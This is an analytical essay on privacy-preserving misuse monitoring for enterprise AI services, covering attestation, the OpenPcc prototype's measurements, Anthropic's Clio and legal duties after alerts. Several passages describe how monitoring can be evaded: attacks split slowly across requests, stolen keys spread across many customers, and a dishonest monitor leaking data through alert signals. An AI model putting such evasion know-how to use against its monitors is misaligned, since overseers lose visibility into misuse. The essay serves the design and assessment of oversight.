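The forum essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists abuse monitoring, along with hardware makers and network operators, among the things users must trust. Attestation confirms which program is running, so the check would still pass if that program included a monitor that sends text to the provider's staff.

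### OpenPcc's measurements and its gaps

The *OpenPcc* prototype ran Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model, on one server with an Intel processor and one H100. The hardware protections added little delay. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and load, they increased the wait for the first word of an answer by a median of 6.73 per cent compared with the same service without them. The largest increase was 28.9 per cent, for a single very short prompt, where the model had so little to do that the fixed overhead made up more of the wait. After the first word, text came out about 4 per cent more slowly.

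Attestation itself takes about two seconds, but the bank doesn't need a new token for every request. If it sends N requests on one token, each carries roughly

2,032 / N + 1.5 milliseconds

That is about 22 milliseconds with 100 requests per token, and less than 4 with 1,000. The client ran on the same physical server as the model, so these figures exclude real network delays.

The security claims are less well supported than the timings. *OpenPcc* rates its own system as fully meeting all seven properties in its comparison table, ahead of those from Apple, Google and Anthropic. But its section on future work acknowledges that the prototype lacks two of them. The prototype reveals the user's network address to the gateway, so it isn't anonymous, and it boots from an ordinary Debian image that outsiders can't reproduce.

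The prototype's checks also look weak in two ways. They accept processors with the status "OutOfDate", which may lack security fixes. And the only software fingerprint mentioned in the description of the client's checks is that of the firmware, the code that starts the machine. If the client checks no other software, a provider could alter the model-serving program to save prompts and still pass. Neither problem is hard to fix, but a bank should want its own policy for accepting a server written down in full.

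The biggest open problem is attesting the many graphics chips that a frontier model needs. The token in *OpenPcc* covers only one processor and one graphics chip. Nvidia has a way to attest a group of its own chips, but there is no settled way to attest a group from several makers.

Other companies have released similar systems. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) describes one that TikTok published as open source in December 2025, with a private chatbot as the example. Mortensen's OpenPCC is a separate project, despite the nearly identical name. All three are built to stop the operator from seeing what users write, which is only half of what EFS and PSP need.

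### Do EFS and PSP offer attestation?

Anthropic doesn't mention attestation in its EFS announcement, and OpenAI doesn't mention it in its August announcement or its API terms. OpenAI leaves PSP's technical details to a white paper, so a buyer should look there first and ask for any guarantee in writing. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS that PSP is harder to verify than to build.

Both companies know the technique. Anthropic co-wrote the white paper on it a year before the retention rule. In a talk for the computing association USENIX, Tetali of OpenAI argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access, and that they give stronger guarantees than policy alone.

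Attesting a misuse monitor is harder than attesting a model server. *OpenPcc* wipes everything after each request, while a monitor has to compare requests over days. One workable design would combine attestation with the bank's own keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a key service that releases a decryption key only to software that proves its identity. If EFS used this design, the monitor would send its signed measurements and a temporary public key to the bank's key service. If the measurements matched the version the bank had approved, the service would send back the key to the data, encrypted so that only the monitor could use it.

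Providers have good reason to keep their detection methods secret, since an attacker could study them, but this secrecy needn't prevent attestation. In the white paper's design, the protected machine runs a generic loader whose code anyone may read, while the model it loads stays encrypted. A bank could inspect the code that limits what leaves the machine without learning what triggers an alert.

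How much data a dishonest monitor could leak depends heavily on the limit on what it can send out. Suppose its only output is a signal with one of ten categories and one of four severities. There are then 40 possible messages, so each signal carries at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. The monitor could still leak a random 16-character password in about 20 false signals. A 10,000-character loan file, well compressed, would take nearly 4,000, and the bank would surely notice. The timing of the signals could carry a little more information. So even a bank that can't inspect the detector could limit how much data leaks, but only if it can verify the limit on the monitor's output.

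Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems, and updates are probably the most awkward in daily use. Every new version of the monitor has a new fingerprint. If banks accept new versions automatically, the provider could introduce a bad one unnoticed. If each bank has to approve each version, a fix for a newly discovered attack might take weeks to reach them all. Incidents are difficult because engineers can't log in to a properly sealed machine to see what went wrong.

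### Learning from totals instead of texts

A provider could also study its customers in bulk instead of examining individual cases. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, was the first well-known tool of this kind. A Claude model read each conversation and wrote a short description without names or other private details. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and the model gave each group a title. Clio dropped groups that came from too few accounts, and a final automated check looked for any private details that remained. Analysts saw the groups, not the conversations. In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

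Clio was useful for safety as well as for market research. It exposed a network of automated accounts writing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. It also revealed errors by the ordinary classifiers, which had, for example, flagged programmers' questions about networks and security as hacking.

Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude that includes the 2025 analysis of a million API transcripts. In 2025, Google researchers built a version called Urania with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. In its simplest form the limit is

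P(result with the data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the data)

where a smaller ε means more privacy.

By the same formula, published totals can't settle an individual case. Suppose the limit covers everything one bank wrote, ε is 1, and an investigator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone is misusing the bank's account. The totals can raise that estimate to at most about 2.7 per cent, which is too low to fairly suspend the bank. A smaller ε would protect privacy better and, by design, make the evidence against any one customer even weaker.

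Clio had no such mathematical limit, and Anthropic didn't rely on totals alone to remove the spam network. For safety work, a few authorised employees could trace a group back to the accounts in it. Aggregates are useful for deciding what to look for, but a person or an automated system then has to check the original text.

### What the provider stops seeing

Under EFS, the customer reviews the alerts. This works well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key, but fails when the attacker is the customer or works on the team that reads the alerts. For example, an employee in the bank's security department who used the model to plan a break-in would be well placed to close the resulting case as a false alarm.

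Providers approve customers individually to keep out criminals, who would find it hard to pose as a large bank. Approval does little about insiders, because every large company has a few dishonest employees. A bank could send each alert to two separate teams, as it probably already does for suspicious trades.

OpenAI receives its own signal and can suspend access in response, which gives some protection against an insider who hides the full alert. Anthropic makes no such promise for EFS. Under temporary ZDR, Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement after misuse, but it would first have to notice the misuse, and its per-request classifiers are weakest against attacks carried out slowly and split across requests.

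OpenAI can also bring back human review through its Safety Retention clause, but it promises to notify the customer in writing first. This is fair to an honest customer, but it also warns a dishonest one that an investigation is starting. Text from before the notice is either gone or in storage that the customer controls and can erase. A gap in that storage would look suspicious but wouldn't reveal what had been there.

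**Patterns across customers** are harder to detect. A thief with keys from 20 companies can send so few requests through each that no single company's traffic looks unusual. Anthropic's description of EFS doesn't make clear whether the software compares different customers' stores. Anthropic, AWS and Google also run the analysis separately, so each would see only part of a campaign that used all three.

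OpenAI's signals could help here. If OpenAI received "cyberattack, high" from five banks on one night, it would have reason to warn them all, although five unrelated security tests would produce the same signals. Banks could also share information directly, as they already do through FS-ISAC, an industry body for sharing news of attacks. That is slower than using software and depends on each bank admitting that it lost a key.

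Slow review delays the response and can also let evidence expire before anyone reads it. Suppose the monitor keeps text for 30 days and the bank's team can handle four alerts a day. If an update to the detector raises the number of alerts from two or three a day to five, the backlog grows by one a day. After 120 days, a new alert waits 30 days for review, and by then the conversations behind it have expired, so the team would have to close the case without reading them. Reviewing the most severe alerts first would help, but only as far as the severity ratings are right.

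**Classifiers may improve more slowly.** A provider that reads flagged text learns whether each alert was right and why. If the bank reviews the alert and doesn't share its conclusion, the provider learns neither. The bank could reply with just "real" or "false", which would reveal no confidential content. Anthropic would then learn that its detector misfires on loan reviews, but not which phrase is responsible. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe a channel for such replies.

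The loss to monitoring is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic still has consumer chats and the many business accounts on ordinary 30-day terms, where most known criminals have presumably been. It will lack harmless traffic from banks, hospitals and law firms, so those customers may keep getting false alarms that a provider with access to their text would have fixed.

**Public threat reports** will probably get thinner for the same reason. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* covers one such report, which described a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video models, and accounts linked to the Chinese government that asked for proposals for monitoring social media. OpenAI could give those details because it could read the prompts, using human reviewers as well as automated systems. If it received only signals, it could publish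 only a count of suspected cyberattacks. Details would have to come from customers, who can share them under both systems but have good reason not to disclose that a thief used their account. Other companies would then learn less about how such attacks work.

### Contesting a false alarm

The customer also faces risks, the most immediate of which is a mistaken suspension. Under PSP, OpenAI decides with less information than the company it is judging. An appeal may mean sharing text. A security firm testing its own systems might accept that, but a law firm or hospital may be unable to share the text that would clear it.

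The customer could disclose less by explaining the work without quoting it, or by sending an excerpt with the names masked. An outside lawyer bound by confidentiality could read the text and report only a conclusion. With attested hardware, a program that both sides had approved could do the same, though by this point a program has already made one mistake. OpenAI described none of these options in August, and it gave no deadline for deciding an appeal. A bank that depends on the model every day should negotiate how it can limit disclosure and how long an appeal can take, and in particular whether its software keeps running during the appeal.

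Under EFS, the bank itself decides whether an alert is false, so it has nothing to appeal unless Anthropic or the cloud company acts separately.

### The permission to read

Customer-held storage can also be breached through the monitoring software, which has standing permission to read the bank's files. An intruder who took over that software or stole its credentials could get as much text as from a provider's log of the same length, and might also reach many other customers' stores.

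But the bank has more control here than it would over a log on someone else's servers. It can limit the permission to reading a single folder, refuse connections from unexpected networks, and set an alarm for unusual volumes. If something looks wrong, it can withdraw the permission within minutes, though that would stop the monitoring and might end the bank's access to the model.

### What an alert obliges the customer to do

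Before EFS or PSP, a bank that didn't know a key had been misused could honestly give that as its excuse, but it can't once it has received an alert. Many legal deadlines run from the moment an organisation learns of an incident or decides how serious it is. American banks must tell their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident is serious enough to threaten their operations or customers. Listed American companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and they must make that decision without unreasonable delay. A stolen AI key will usually fall well short of either threshold, but someone still has to investigate to find out.

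HIPAA is stricter, because it treats a breach as discovered on the day the hospital would have known about it with reasonable diligence. A hospital that left an alert unread for two months could find that it had already missed the deadline for notifying patients.

An ignored warning can also become evidence in a lawsuit. In 2014 a federal judge allowed banks to sue Target for negligence after thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. One of the banks' allegations was that Target had failed to act on warning signs as the attack began. A company attacked through a bank's stolen key might try a similar argument. Its case would be harder because the bank had no dealings with it, but the bank would find it difficult to call the harm unforeseeable if it had left a Safety Case unopened.

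OpenAI holds customers with reduced logging responsible for their users, so a customer that gets an alert and does nothing risks losing its contract as well as being sued.

In Europe, a company that opens the case may be reading an employee's conversations. The GDPR protects employees' data too, and in countries such as Germany the works council usually has a say in how an employer monitors staff. A company should settle its rules for opening cases before the first alert arrives.

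If a lawsuit becomes likely, the bank must also preserve the flagged conversations, which are the ones it least wants anyone to read. It would have to exempt them from its normal deletion cycle and might keep them for years.
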